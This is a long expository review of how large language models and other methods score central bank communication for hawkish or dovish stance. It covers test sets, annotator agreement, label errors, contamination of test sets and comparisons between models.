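# Large language models applied to financial and economic text: what has been validated and what remains unverified

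## What the models are asked to do with financial and economic text

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. Central banks, investors and academic economists use them to turn writing about the economy into numerical estimates, such as how strict a central bank sounds, how much of a year's news coverage concerns trouble at banks, or how likely an interest-rate rise is next month. The texts include news, company reports and investment banks' notes to clients. Central bank communication is the easiest place to begin because it is public and dated, and traders respond to it immediately.

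### What central banks publish, and why the wording matters

A central bank sets a short-term interest rate, which influences the cost of borrowing across the economy. In the United States, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), a body within the Federal Reserve, sets this rate. It announces each decision in a statement, and the chair then takes questions at a press conference. Three weeks after the meeting, the committee publishes minutes that summarise the discussion. Statements are usually one or two pages long and minutes about ten, according to Patterson (2025) in *Assessing the Alignment of FOMC Statements with Minutes using Large Language Models*.

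Lustenberger, Rossi and Zeitz (2026), in *Central bank communication*, collected more than 10,000 speeches by Federal Reserve officials from 1914 to 2024 and found that the presidents of the regional Reserve Banks gave the majority. Most of those presidents have no vote on interest rates in any given year. A Federal Reserve vice chair, in a speech reposted by Compliance Alliance, also cited research finding that the Chair's speeches matter more to markets than the Vice Chair's. A plain average over all speeches is therefore a poor guide to where policy is going, however accurately a model interprets each one.

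The Federal Reserve's communications changed abruptly in 2026. Kevin Warsh, the new chair, thinks markets rely too heavily on forward guidance, the Fed's hints about its next moves. Rugaber (2026), in *Warsh's gamble*, reported that the June statement had 132 words, down from 341 in April, and contained no forward guidance. In October, Warsh also announced strategy meetings that would produce no policy decision, according to Central Banking's *Fed holds rates as Warsh cuts number of meetings* (2026). Scoring methods tuned on the older statements now have much less text to score and no forward guidance.

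A central bank's wording can move markets because it changes the interest rates investors expect in the future. The yield on a two-year government bond is roughly the average short-term rate that investors expect over the next two years, plus a premium for tying up the money. Today's decision settles only the first few weeks of that average. If a press conference persuades investors that the policy rate will be a quarter of a point higher throughout the second year, the two-year yield should rise by about an eighth of a point, with no change in today's rate. Yields can even move in the opposite direction from the policy rate. Lieberknecht (2025), an economist at the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, uses the European Central Bank (ECB) press conference of October 2022 as a case study. The ECB raised its rate, and two-year German yields fell by 0.20 percentage points. After Warsh's first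 meeting in June 2026, the American two-year yield rose from 4.05 to 4.16 percent, as Rugaber reported, though nobody can cleanly separate the effects of the statement, the answers to reporters and the missing guidance.

In economics, a text's stance is the direction of policy it signals. A hawkish text signals tighter policy, meaning higher rates; a dovish text signals easier policy; a neutral text signals neither. The *Transcript of Chairman Warsh's Press Conference Opening Statement* (2026), from October 28, contains a hawkish example: "It's our responsibility to get inflation down." *A Large-Scale LLM Analysis of Central Bank Communication* (Gregarek, Silva and colleagues, 2026) includes a dovish sentence that begins "Lower inflation will bring the necessary predictability and stability to economic activity". Labeling that sentence dovish requires a small inference that falling inflation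 leaves room for lower rates.

Hawkish remarks can be optimistic about the economy. In the same October remarks, Warsh described strong growth, robust investment and very few claims for unemployment insurance, all good news that makes a rate rise easier to justify. A tool that sorts text into good and bad news can therefore sort every sentence correctly and still get the stance backwards.

### How a sentence becomes a label

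The oldest automatic method is the dictionary. A researcher lists hawkish and dovish words, counts how many of each a text contains, and takes the difference, usually as a share of the total. The method takes little computation, and anyone can check it by hand, but it ignores how the words fit together. Warsh said of financial conditions in October, "I'm unwilling and unable to call them tight." If "tight" is on the hawkish list, this counts as one hawkish hit. That result is sensible, since a chair who finds conditions not yet tight may well want them tighter, but it is right only by accident. The phrase "we no longer need tight policy" would get the same hit, though it means the reverse. Dictionaries also don't identify whom a statement concerns. Leipzig University's *CentralBankRoBERTa* (2024) criticizes them for this and describes a model by Moritz Pfeifer and Vincent Marohl that sorts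 sentences by both their tone and the part of the economy they address.

That model belongs to a second family, the fine-tuned encoders. An encoder is a comparatively small language model that reads a whole sentence at once and converts it into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings. The researcher then trains it further on hand-labelled sentences until it can use the numbers to assign labels from a fixed set. In *CB-LMs*, Gambacorta, Kwon and colleagues first retrained encoders on central bank speeches, policy documents and research papers. For the stance task, they fine-tuned these on 80 percent of a set of hand-labelled sentences from FOMC statements, according to a summary by SUERF, a European forum for monetary and financial economists. Some of the resulting encoders classified FOMC statements better than much larger generative models.

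Generative models, the kind behind ChatGPT, can classify text without labelled examples, which economists call zero-shot use. The user pastes in a sentence with an instruction such as "Answer hawkish, dovish or neutral", and the model continues the text. To do this, the model computes a score for every possible next word. It converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all of them. If the scores are 2.0 for "hawkish", 0.5 for "neutral" and 0 for "dovish", and every other word is ignored, the probabilities are about 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10. A researcher can keep only the most probable label, or subtract the dovish probability from the hawkish one to get a graded score, here 0.64.

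The 0.74 is the model's probability of answering "hawkish" when given this sentence and this instruction. It is not the probability that interest rates will rise, and it does not guarantee that experts would call 74 out of 100 such sentences hawkish. Only a comparison with experts' labels can show whether they would.

Encoders are still used because they cost less to run than large generative models. Gregarek and colleagues at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) fine-tuned a compact multilingual encoder to label more than 25 million sentences from 171 central banks, because they judged large generative models too expensive at that scale. Federal Reserve staff have explored a compromise between large and small models. *LLM on a Budget*, a paper by Luccioli, Iyengar and colleagues on the Federal Reserve (2025) working paper list, uses a form of distillation, in which a small model is trained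 to reproduce a large model's answers and then processes most of the text.

A model's training cutoff, the date after which it has seen no training text, matters for any forecasting task. A model with a cutoff in early 2026 can read Warsh's October remarks if someone pastes them in, but it learned nothing from them in training. In contrast, the same model has probably been trained on years of articles about what the ECB did after its October 2022 statement. A dictionary doesn't contain this kind of information about later events, although the person who chose its words may have known about them.

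### Two tasks, two kinds of proof

A model can do two tasks with the remark about tight financial conditions. The first is to identify what policy stance the sentence expresses. The right answer is whatever expert readers of central bank language would say (here, probably hawkish), and they had all the information they needed on October 28. The second is to forecast whether the FOMC will raise its rate at its next decision. Expertise in reading cannot settle that, because the answer depends on a decision that had not been made when Warsh spoke.

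To test how well a model reads text, a researcher has people label a set of texts, withholds those labels from the model, and counts how often the model's labels match theirs. Testing how well it forecasts requires outcomes from after the date of each text. It also requires a measure of what investors already expected, because predicting a rate rise they all foresaw adds no new information.

Success at classifying the tone of policymakers' remarks is little evidence of success at predicting rate decisions, and vice versa. On October 28, a reader would have had good reason to call Warsh's remarks hawkish, and Central Banking reported that two officials, Cook and Hammack, pushed for a quarter-point rise, but the Committee left its rate unchanged.

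Human professionals show the same gap on a larger scale. *Fed Communication and Market Attention* (Milo, 2026) studied more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters. Federal Reserve communication improved their expectations of near-term policy but worsened their expectations of economic outcomes and Treasury yields. Milo's explanation is that the communication draws forecasters' attention away from independent research on the economy. If this holds for people who read these texts for a living, we should not assume that a model that reads them accurately can also forecast yields or growth.

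A model can also forecast correctly without using the text it is given. If asked in 2026 to "predict" what the ECB did after October 2022, it may reproduce the answer from its training data, a problem known as look-ahead leakage. To address this, Hartwig, Juengling and Schaefer (2026) ran ChatGPT under three conditions, telling it to use only the document, only information available up to the publication date, or all the information it had. They report that its scores picked up changes of tone as much as six months before the policy rate moved, and that it clearly outperformed word counts. But telling a model to disregard information does not remove that information from the model, so a six-month lead on past decisions is weaker evidence than the same lead on future decisions would be.

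Gregarek and colleagues tested their encoder's reading accuracy separately from the link between its output and later events, so the first result does not depend on the second. On 360 held-out real central bank sentences labelled by experts, the encoder was about as accurate as the much larger GPT-4o. They also computed a net score for each policy decision, (H − D) / (H + D), where H and D are the numbers of hawkish and dovish sentences. A decision with six hawkish sentences and two dovish ones scores 0.5. Across 160 economies, the part of this score that came from forward-looking sentences moved together with later policy rates and market interest rates. They caution in their slides that this does not establish causality. A central bank that talks about inflation and then raises rates may be responding to inflation both times.

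### Who uses them in 2026

By 2024, Federal Reserve staff were testing ready-made models on the Fed's own texts. In *Using Generative AI Models to Understand FOMC Monetary Policy Discussions*, Dunn, Meade and colleagues (2024) asked several models to identify the topics of policy deliberations. They did this partly because the public may increasingly learn about economic policy through such models, and little was known about how well the models handle the subject.

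By October 2026, the interest had spread to other countries' central banks. *Assessing Monetary Policy Globally* (Xu and Vilán, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff note of October 9, uses evidence from LLMs and semi-structural models to assess monetary policy across countries. Semi-structural models are small systems of equations that take a few relationships from economic theory, such as the effect of interest rates on spending, and estimate the rest from data. The note starts from the observation, printed in its *FEDS Notes* listing, that speeches, press conferences and forward guidance shape expectations alongside interest rates and asset purchases.

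The word "stance" can mean two different things. An IMF guide for policymakers gives the long-standing economic definition, which is the policy rate after inflation minus the neutral rate, the level that neither stimulates the economy nor holds it back. With a policy rate of 4 percent, expected inflation of 2.5 percent and a neutral rate of 1 percent after inflation, the gap is 0.5 percentage points and policy is mildly tight. A text score instead measures the direction in which officials say they are leaning. If a central bank holds rates well above neutral while talking about cutting them, a positive gap and a dovish score can both be correct. The gap is also an estimate, because nobody observes the neutral rate directly, so it cannot serve as a definitive check on the text score.

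At the ECB, Ebener and McGregor (2026) studied how analysts interpret the central bank's decisions in *What analysts hear and why it matters for monetary policy*. They used a GPT model to score analysts' reports from six investment banks, comparing reports from the week before each ECB decision with those from the day of the decision through the week after. They measure how the decision surprised analysts by taking the change in score and removing the part associated with revised views on inflation and economic activity. This measure correlates only weakly to moderately with surprises measured from market prices, so it captures either new information or noise. They argue that it captures information, because economic activity, prices and employment fall in the years after a hawkish shift.

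*ECB perception of non-banks* (Dalloul and Mimun, 2026) presents an index of how ECB speeches from 1998 to 2025 describe investment funds, insurers and other lenders outside the banking system. Dalloul and Mimun fine-tuned their model on 1,300 sentences they had labelled by hand, because no existing tool did the job accurately. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* of May 2026 presented a tool closer to forecasting. According to Digital Watch's *ECB explores AI tools for monitoring financial stability risks*, the tool uses LLMs and news coverage to judge how likely and how severe possible triggers of financial trouble are.

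*Monetary-Intelligent Language Agent (MILA)* (Geiger, Kanelis and colleagues, 2025) describes a system the Bundesbank built to score ECB communication from −1 (dovish) to +1 (hawkish), with separate scores for inflation and interest rates. In Lieberknecht's charts, the two scores diverge in late 2021, before the ECB's first rate rise. The Bundesbank's *Monetary policy communication according to artificial intelligence* (2025) warns that if everyone relies on AI analyses, even flawless ones, market participants have less reason to gather and weigh information themselves, and opinion may become less diverse.

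Outside the central banks, Econvitals' *Fedspeak Tracker* publishes hawkish-to-dovish scores that an LLM assigns to Federal Reserve officials' speeches under fixed written instructions. These instructions help make scores comparable across speeches, though the scores could still all err in the same direction. In *Tracking central bank narratives with LLMs*, the investment firm Fulcrum Asset Management explains how it breaks down each speech's stance into the forces behind it, such as tariffs, artificial intelligence or the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. It ties every score to particular sentences, and its staff can overrule the scores. The article, which Fulcrum classes as a marketing communication, is good evidence that a fund manager works this way in 2026, but it offers no evidence that the scores are right or make money.

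## Defining the label and building a human-labelled test set

Someone has to decide the right answer before a hawkishness score can be checked, and economists take that answer from a human-labelled test set. Most of the trouble is in the rules annotators follow when labelling, because "is this hawkish?" can mean several things.

### Choosing what to label

A label can apply to a sentence or to a whole document. Sentences are quick to judge, and labelling them lets a reader trace a document's score back to particular words. A label for the whole document reflects how its parts weigh against each other. *GPT Deciphering Fedspeak* (2024) tried both, using GPT-4 to place each FOMC statement on a five-point scale and also averaging the labels for its sentences. For press conferences, *FMPAF* (2024) found sentences more effective than longer stretches of conversation.

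The choice between labelling whole statements and single sentences also changes how much text is labelled neutral. A statement can lean one way overall even if half its sentences are neutral. In *Does FOMC Tone Really Matter?* (2025), a small OpenAI model labelled 72 whole FOMC announcements and classed only 25 percent of them as neutral. In the standard test, described below, people labelled single sentences and classed 48 percent as neutral.

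A label can describe a text's tone or the change in tone since the last meeting. Suppose a statement scores 0.5 in June and 0.2 in July, on a scale where 1 is fully hawkish. The July statement is still hawkish, but traders used to June's wording will take it as a step towards easing. Tang and Yang (2026) argue in *Mind the Shift* that market reactions depend on this shift as well as on the tone, and they model the two together. The three datasets below can't test a measure of change, because their annotators never compared one meeting's text with the next. A test set for change would need annotators to read consecutive statements side by side and judge which is more hawkish.

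The label also needs to specify whose stance it describes. In October 2026 two officials pushed for a rate rise, but the committee held rates steady. The officials' remarks should be labelled hawkish, but the committee's position probably shouldn't be. Minutes constantly mix individual and committee views, moving from "most participants" to "one member" within a paragraph.

Much of what a central bank publishes, such as greetings, meeting dates and footnotes, has no bearing on policy. Some researchers label these sentences neutral and others put them in a separate class, which can change a score built from the labels. A document might have 10 hawkish sentences, 4 dovish ones, 6 balanced ones and 20 about logistics. Subtracting the number of dovish sentences from the number of hawkish ones and dividing by the total gives 6/40, or 0.15. Leaving the logistics sentences out of the total gives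 6/20, or 0.30. The IMF formula from the previous section, which divides by hawkish and dovish sentences only, gives 6/14, or 0.43.

Labelling rules differ even for a plain report of a rate decision. *Reading Copom's Tone* (2026), a framework for scoring Brazil's rate-setting committee, treats such a sentence as neutral. The instructions for the World Central Banks dataset, discussed below, give a unanimous vote to raise rates as an example of a hawkish sentence. Both rules are reasonable. The first suits a researcher who wants to know what the words add to the decision, and the second suits one who wants the whole policy signal, including the decision.

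### The standard test

Shah, Paturi and Chava (2023), in *Trillion Dollar Words*, built the test that most later work uses. They collected about 172,000 sentences from FOMC minutes, officials' speeches and the chair's press conferences through October 2022. They kept only sentences containing a term from a fixed list, such as "inflation", "interest rate" or "unemployment", and only speeches whose titles passed the same filter. They then drew five random sentences from each remaining document, or all of them if it had fewer, which gave 2,379 to label. Because one clause in a Fed sentence often counters another, they also made a version that splits sentences at words like "but" and "although". This version has 2,480 pieces. According to *FinAnchor* (2026), its official test portion has 496.

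Two researchers who had taken finance courses labelled everything independently. Hawkish and dovish had their usual meanings, and neutral covered sentences that were mixed, pointed to no change or had nothing to do with policy. The two agreed on 90.68 percent of the split sentences and went back to a written guide when they disagreed.

Under the guide, rising inflation, falling unemployment, a weaker dollar and higher house prices count as hawkish. Rising productivity counts as dovish, presumably because an economy that produces more per hour can grow without pushing up prices. The labels therefore often record the state of the economy and leave the reader to infer the policy conclusion. Kanganis and Keith (2025) object to this in *OP-FED*, citing a sentence labelled dovish that mentions only muted American inflation, not policy.

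That objection seems right if the aim is to measure what officials advocate, but it is weaker if the aim is to measure what a trader would infer, since traders routinely make the same inference from low inflation to lower rates.

Shah and colleagues scored models by weighted F1. For each class, precision (P) is the share of the model's labels that are right, and recall (R) is the share of the class that the model finds. F1 combines them as 2PR/(P + R), and weighted F1 averages the three classes' scores, weighting each by the class's share of the sentences. In *LabelFusion-TS*, Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser (2026) removed duplicates and conflicting labels, leaving 2,312 sentences, of which 48 percent were neutral, 27 percent dovish and 25 percent hawkish. With those shares, a program that always answers "neutral" would get a weighted F1 of about 0.31.

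On the unsplit sentences, Shah and colleagues got 0.717 from RoBERTa-large, a fine-tuned encoder, and 0.587 from the ChatGPT model of May 2023 without labelled examples. A word-list method got 0.497. A ready-made financial sentiment model, with good news counted as dovish and bad news as hawkish, got 0.425. (Scores for newer models belong to the next section.)

The type of text also mattered. RoBERTa-large scored 0.663 on speeches when trained on minutes and press conferences, compared with 0.717 when trained on speeches. A test set drawn from minutes is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model will do on speeches.

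### How much agreement is luck

Two annotators who labelled at random would still agree some of the time, especially if one class is very common. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With observed agreement p_o and chance agreement p_e,

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two people agree on 80 percent of sentences, and each uses the three labels in the proportions above. They would both choose neutral by chance 0.48² of the time, and adding the same calculation for the other two labels gives p_e = 0.48² + 0.27² + 0.25² ≈ 0.37. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.37) / (1 − 0.37), or about 0.68. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

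Shah and colleagues report only the raw percentage. If their annotators used the labels in roughly those proportions, 90.68 percent agreement gives a kappa of about 0.85, which is high for a judgement like this one. But if 92.5 percent of sentences were neutral and the rest split evenly, two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree 86 percent of the time, so the same 90.68 percent would give a kappa of only 0.34.

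High agreement also doesn't show that the labels are correct, because two careful annotators will both repeat a mistake in the guide. One entry that looks like a mistake lists a reduction in bank reserves as dovish and an increase as hawkish. Taken at face value, this is backwards, since a central bank that drains reserves is normally tightening.

### Labels worth arguing with

Some sentences are hard to label because their words don't show the direction of policy. The phrase "act as appropriate", an example used by Schlee and colleagues, could promise more rises during a run of rises and more cuts during a run of cuts. They report finding it in a dovish sentence from June 2019 and a neutral one from February 2000, but the two sentences share only the words "as appropriate". The 2000 sentence is a recommendation that the Fed "update them as appropriate", where "them" refers to the ranges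 it had to publish for money and debt growth. In the 2019 sentence, the committee will act "as appropriate to sustain the expansion", just after a mention of muted inflation, so the surrounding words supply the dovish reading. If that sentence were cut down to "the Committee will act as appropriate", nobody could label it without knowing the date.

The released labels, on the data-sharing site Hugging Face as *fomc communication*, contain better examples. Here are some, with an assessment of each.

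| What the sentence conveys | Published label | Is it defensible? |
|---|---|---|
| After adjustments, unemployment "would be 10 percent" | Hawkish | No. The guide counts higher unemployment as dovish. |
| Interest rates are close to "the effective lower bound", below which the Fed can't easily cut | Hawkish | Hardly. The problem is too little room to ease. |
| Inflation "has continued to run below our longer-run objective" | Dovish | Yes, under the guide. |
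| Underlying inflation "continued to be somewhat low" relative to the Fed's mandate | Neutral | Not alongside the previous row. |
| With low inflation and slack, the committee "saw no need for tightening" | Neutral | Yes, if "no change" means neutral, though both facts point to dovish. |
| Mr. Plosser warned that the committee "could not afford to wait" on inflation | Hawkish | Yes, as one member's view. |
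| One member "did not agree" that the outlook called for more easing | Neutral | Only as the committee's view, which makes it inconsistent with the Plosser label. |

A bibliography entry and the text of a table about displaced workers are also labelled neutral. These labels follow the rules, but predicting them correctly is very little evidence that a model can interpret text about monetary policy.

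These individual cases don't give an error rate for the whole set. The dates are a more systematic problem. One sentence about COVID-19 cases is dated 2007. Schlee and colleagues traced 1,692 sentences to documents with a known date and found that the year given in the dataset was wrong for the large majority. Anyone who uses the year column to train on earlier sentences and test on later ones will therefore mix the two.

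### Twenty-five central banks

Shah, Sukhani and colleagues (2025), in *Words That Unite The World*, extended the exercise from the Fed to 25 central banks. Their World Central Banks dataset takes 1,000 sentences per bank, spread evenly over the available years, mostly from English-language minutes or their closest equivalent. They dropped the keyword filter and added an "irrelevant" class for greetings and logistics. Each of the 25,000 sentences is also labelled for whether it is forward-looking and whether it expresses uncertainty.

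The 104 annotators were unpaid volunteers and students earning research credit, most from science and engineering. Four people worked on each bank. They studied its mandate and history, labelled 100 practice sentences, separately drafted labelling guides and merged them into one. They then labelled the sentences without seeing each other's answers, settled disagreements in pairs, and passed everything to an expert for review. The team reports agreement between annotators for each bank.

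To test whether separate guides were worth the effort, the team had two annotators label 500 sentences from Egypt's central bank using the guide for Canada, then compared the results with labels made under the Egyptian guide. About a third of the stance labels differed. That is a large share, but it probably overstates the effect of the guide, because different people did the two sets of labelling and would have disagreed somewhat even with the same instructions.

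One of the team's examples from this comparison is puzzling. The team gives "hawkish" as the correct label for a fall in Egyptian core inflation (which excludes the most volatile prices) from 8.9 to 7.9 percent, but "dovish" for a fall in headline inflation to 5.6 percent. The hawkish label makes sense only if the annotators were judging the level of inflation rather than its direction.

RoBERTa-large, trained on all the banks together, averaged a weighted F1 of 0.740 on stance. Scores ranged from 0.634 for Brazil to 0.836 for Egypt, with 0.749 for the FOMC. Llama-3-70B, the best model without labelled examples, averaged 0.620. On the Czech National Bank, which the team had kept out of training, the trained model scored 0.800, so some of what it learned carried over to a new bank. The 0.740 average does not show an improvement over the 0.717 from 2023, because the newer test has four classes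 instead of three and uses different documents, and some sentences, such as one giving the date of the next meeting, are presumably easy to classify.

### Whose view is it?

Op-Fed, the dataset by Kanganis and Keith, labels individual speakers' views on monetary policy. It draws on verbatim transcripts of FOMC meetings from 1977 to 2008, which the Fed releases after five years. Annotators first decide whether a sentence expresses an opinion, and then whether it concerns monetary policy. If both answers are yes, they judge whether it supports, contradicts or is neutral towards the statement "We should tighten monetary policy." They also record how much surrounding text they needed.

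In the finished dataset, 138 of the 162 sentences labelled for context required information from outside the sentence. For example, a reader can't tell the stance of "I would go with 'B' also" without knowing what B was.

Only 7.5 percent of the sentences in a random pilot sample of 200 took a side on policy. To avoid paying people to label hundreds of irrelevant sentences, Kanganis and Keith used active learning: after each batch of labels, they trained a small model and had people label the sentences it classified with the least confidence. This raised the share to 13.5 percent in the final set of 1,044 sentences.

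In the standard test, 52 percent of sentences are hawkish or dovish, far more than in the pilot transcripts. Suppose a classifier catches 80 percent of the sentences that take a side and wrongly assigns a side to 10 percent of the rest. On a collection like the standard test, about 90 percent of the sentences it flags would take a side, compared with only 39 percent on the pilot transcripts. This difference is one reason economists who use these labels in a regression draw a fresh validation sample from their own texts.

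Three undergraduate economics majors, one of them an author, labelled each Op-Fed sentence independently after two training sessions, and the majority label was used. Their agreement on stance was moderate at best, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.55 (a chance-corrected measure like kappa that allows more than two annotators). Kanganis and Keith discarded sentences with no majority before computing alpha, which inflates it, although active learning had the opposite effect by selecting hard sentences. Agreement on the simpler question of whether a sentence is an opinion fell from 0.65 in the first batch to 0.41 in the last.

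The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, reached 80 percent accuracy on opinions and 61 percent on stance. Always choosing the most common stance would have scored 59 percent. With only 159 sentences, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so accuracy alone doesn't show that the model beats a constant answer. The gap is wider on weighted F1, where the model scored 0.63 and the constant answer 0.44, because a constant answer never finds the rarer classes. Individual annotators matched the majority 79 to 89 percent of the time, but each had a vote in that majority, so the human figures are somewhat inflated. The models date from 2025, so the result doesn't establish what current ones can do.

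Op-Fed also has debatable labels. At the meeting of October 6, 1979, a speaker proposed raising the discount rate (the rate at which the Fed lends to banks) to 12 percent and increasing reserve requirements. The sentence "That sounds like a good idea" appears in the middle of these remarks and is labelled as opposing tightening. The "idea" seems to be telling bankers not to push their own lending rates too high, which isn't opposition to tighter Fed policy. The surrounding remarks all support tightening.

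### Reading a model's score when people disagree

Errors in the labels lower the measured accuracy of a good model. Suppose one label in ten is wrong, and a model classifies 85 percent of sentences correctly, with mistakes unrelated to the annotators'. The model agrees with a correct label on 0.85 × 0.90 = 76.5 percent of sentences, and with a wrong label on just under 1 percent, where it happens to make the same mistake as the annotators. Its measured accuracy is therefore about 77 percent, and even a model that made no mistakes would score only 90 percent.

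A model can agree with the final labels more often than the annotators agreed with each other, because discussion and expert review can make those labels better than either annotator's first attempt. But a high score can be misleading if the model trained on labels from the same annotators, since it may have learned their habits, including the odd ones.

This complicates the comparison between fine-tuned encoders and models that get only instructions. The encoder has seen hundreds or thousands of examples of the labelling rules, for instance that higher productivity is dovish. Shah, Sukhani and colleagues asked a person to label 50 ECB sentences without the guide, and that person scored below GPT-4.1. One person and 50 sentences are weak evidence about human ability, but the result suggests that part of the score measures knowledge of the rules. However, adding the guide to Llama-3-70B's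 instructions improved its stance score only marginally, so missing rules are unlikely to explain the whole gap, unless the model used them poorly.

The sentences where the model and the annotators disagree are the most informative to examine. A model that errs mainly on sentences that split the annotators has a less serious problem than one that misreads sentences they all found obvious. Checking this requires each annotator's separate labels, which Kanganis and Keith have released alongside the majority vote.

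### Once the answers are public

All three datasets are free to download with their labels, so other researchers can find the errors described above, but the labels can also end up in the training data of later models. An adapted copy of *fomc communication* that spells out "hawkish" or "dovish" beside each sentence is already in circulation. A model trained on such a copy can give the right answer from memory, in which case its score doesn't measure how well it classifies new sentences.

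Openly training a model on the training portion is fair, and *A Comparative Analysis of Instruction Fine-Tuning LLMs for Financial Text Classification* (2024) did so, splitting the data by the original method. The problem arises when a general-purpose model has also been trained on the test portion by accident. This almost certainly didn't affect the 2023 ChatGPT score, since Shah and colleagues ran the model in the same month they published. Outsiders usually can't tell whether models trained since then have had the test portion in their training data.

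The indefensible labels offer a rough check for whether a model was trained on the test set. If it labels 10 percent unemployment hawkish when given only a plain definition, and repeats several other such errors, it probably was. Labelling new sentences from after the model's training cutoff and keeping them private is safer. This could also add the Fed's shorter statements under Warsh, which are missing from a test set that ends in October 2022.

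## Choosing a model and measuring how well it reads

Researchers can use a human-labelled test set to compare methods of scoring the rest of a collection before choosing one. The table lists the usual methods. Each needs the test set in addition to the labels listed, to show how often it is wrong.

| Method | Labels needed | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary | None | Almost nothing | Misses negation and context |
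| Fine-tuned encoder | Hundreds or thousands for each task | Labelling and training, then very little | Loses accuracy on new periods and new kinds of text |
| Large model, instructions only (zero-shot) | None | A small fee per text, or hardware to run an open model | Labels change with the wording of the instructions |
| Large model with examples in the prompt | A handful, or a pool to choose from | Higher fees, because prompts are longer | Badly chosen examples lower accuracy |
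| Fine-tuned large model | About a thousand in the main published test | Training, then fees or hardware | Can get worse when labels are few |
| Combination | A few hundred | The cost of every part | Hard to tell which part helps |

Running costs matter less than they used to. Liu, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Decision Models for Financial NLP*, paid between 2 and 5 cents per 1,000 English sentences to run two commercial models. At those prices, the 25 million sentences that the IMF team thought too many for a large model would cost roughly $500 to $1,300. Human annotation is now the bigger expense. The annotators Kanganis and Keith hired averaged 50 seconds per sentence, so three people each labelling the same 1,000 sentences would spend about 42 hours in total.

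### The score to beat

The simplest baseline for any model is a program that always gives the same answer. In the standard FOMC test, always answering "neutral" gives an accuracy of 48 percent but a weighted F1 of only about 0.31. The program's F1 is about 0.65 on neutral sentences (2 × 0.48 × 1 / (0.48 + 1)) and zero on the other two classes, so the weighted average is 0.48 × 0.65.

Accuracy can therefore make a program that has learned nothing look halfway competent, and the problem gets worse as one class makes up more of the data. Liu and colleagues used a set of earnings calls in which 85 percent of companies went on to beat analysts' forecasts. Both of their commercial models were less accurate than a program that always predicts a beat.

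### Encoders against large models

Hansen and Kazinnik (2024) made the early case for using ChatGPT without labels in *Can ChatGPT Decipher Fedspeak?*, first circulated in 2023. They found that GPT models matched human readers' classifications of FOMC announcements much more closely than other common methods did, and that GPT-4 explained its labels about as well as a person. The result is now mainly of historical interest because the models and the encoders they compete with have changed.

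Gambacorta and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, ran a broader comparison in 2024. They adapted two encoders, BERT and RoBERTa, to central bank writing by hiding random words in 37,037 research papers and 18,345 speeches and training the encoders to guess them. This taught the models the vocabulary. Given 100 stock phrases with one word blanked out, such as "Bretton ___ system", the adapted models filled in about 90 correctly, compared with 60 for plain RoBERTa and 53 for plain BERT.

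The gain in classifying stance was much smaller. Gambacorta and colleagues fine-tuned models on a random 80 percent of 1,243 labelled sentences from FOMC statements of 1997 to 2010 and tested them on the rest, repeating this with 30 different splits. The best adapted model averaged 84 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for plain RoBERTa. Adapting BERT brought no clear improvement. A researcher with a thousand labels can therefore get most of this accuracy from an off-the-shelf encoder.

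They also tried large models on one of these splits, with accuracy as follows.

| Model | Instructions only | Five random examples | Three similar examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56% | 69% | 71% | 88% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 71% | 73% | 81% | – |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, 8-bit | 72% | 68% | 76% | – |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct, 4-bit | 71% | 38% | – | 73% |
| Mistral 7B | 50% | – | 66% | 38% or 68%, depending on the training method |

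GPT-3.5 fine-tuned on labelled examples beat GPT-4 without fine-tuning. But adding five random labelled examples to the prompt cut the accuracy of the 4-bit Llama model (a version compressed to save memory) from 71 to 38 percent, while a less compressed version lost only four percentage points with the same examples. Gambacorta and colleagues could not determine the cause but suspect overfitting. It is therefore worth rerunning the accuracy test after adding examples to a prompt.

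The test portion had only about 250 sentences, so the margin of error on the 88 percent is about 4 points either way. The result is precise enough to show that fine-tuning helped GPT-3.5, but not that the fine-tuned model beats an encoder that scored 84 percent.

The ranking reversed on longer texts. Gambacorta and colleagues classified 237 summaries of American monetary policy news, which averaged five sentences. Their three best encoders, fine-tuned on 80 percent of the items, reached 58 to 65 percent accuracy. Given only instructions, GPT-3.5 reached 64 percent, GPT-4 80 percent and Llama 3 70B 81 percent.

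The encoders' drop in performance could be due to the longer texts or to the smaller training set, which had only about 190 items here, compared with nearly 1,000 in the sentence test. Gambacorta and colleagues also checked their labels against that day's move in the market-implied probability of a rate change, so the labels may reflect market reactions as well as what the text conveys.

### Why later sentences make a harder test

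A random split, like the one in the BIS test, puts sentences from the same months in both the training and test sets, whereas in actual use nobody has labels from the months they are about to score. FOMC statements also reuse whole sentences from one meeting to the next, so a model may train on a near-copy of a test sentence. Even without copies, it can learn that nearly everything officials said in the spring of 2020 was dovish, and then classify test sentences correctly by recognising the period instead of interpreting the text.

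Schlee and colleagues avoided this in August 2026 by splitting the standard test by date. They used 1,274 sentences up to September 2015 for training and the 418 later ones, through 2022, for testing. Their system, LabelFusion-TS, combines three models:

- A RoBERTa-large encoder, which they trained first on 13,017 sentences labelled automatically by a large model and then on the human labels.
- That same large model, the 31-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 4, which labels each sentence from the instructions that Shah and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2023.
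- A small network that sees no text at all, only six daily series, including the policy rate, the two-year yield, share prices and inflation, for the 126 business days before the document came out.

A small voting network turns the three outputs into one label. Training involves some randomness, so Schlee and colleagues trained each trainable part three times and evaluated all 27 combinations.

| System | Weighted F1, 2015–2022 |
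|---|---|
| Market and economic series only | 0.373 |
| Gemma 4, instructions only | 0.641 |
| Encoder | 0.661 |
| Full system, average of 27 versions | 0.674 |
| Full system, 27 versions pooled into one | 0.702 |

The market data are meant to settle ambiguous phrases like "act as appropriate", and the training years offer some support for this idea. In those years, 66 percent of sentences were hawkish after the policy rate had risen by at least 0.1 percentage points over the window, compared with 38 percent after it had fallen by at least that much. These percentages presumably leave out neutral sentences, since only a quarter of the whole set is hawkish.

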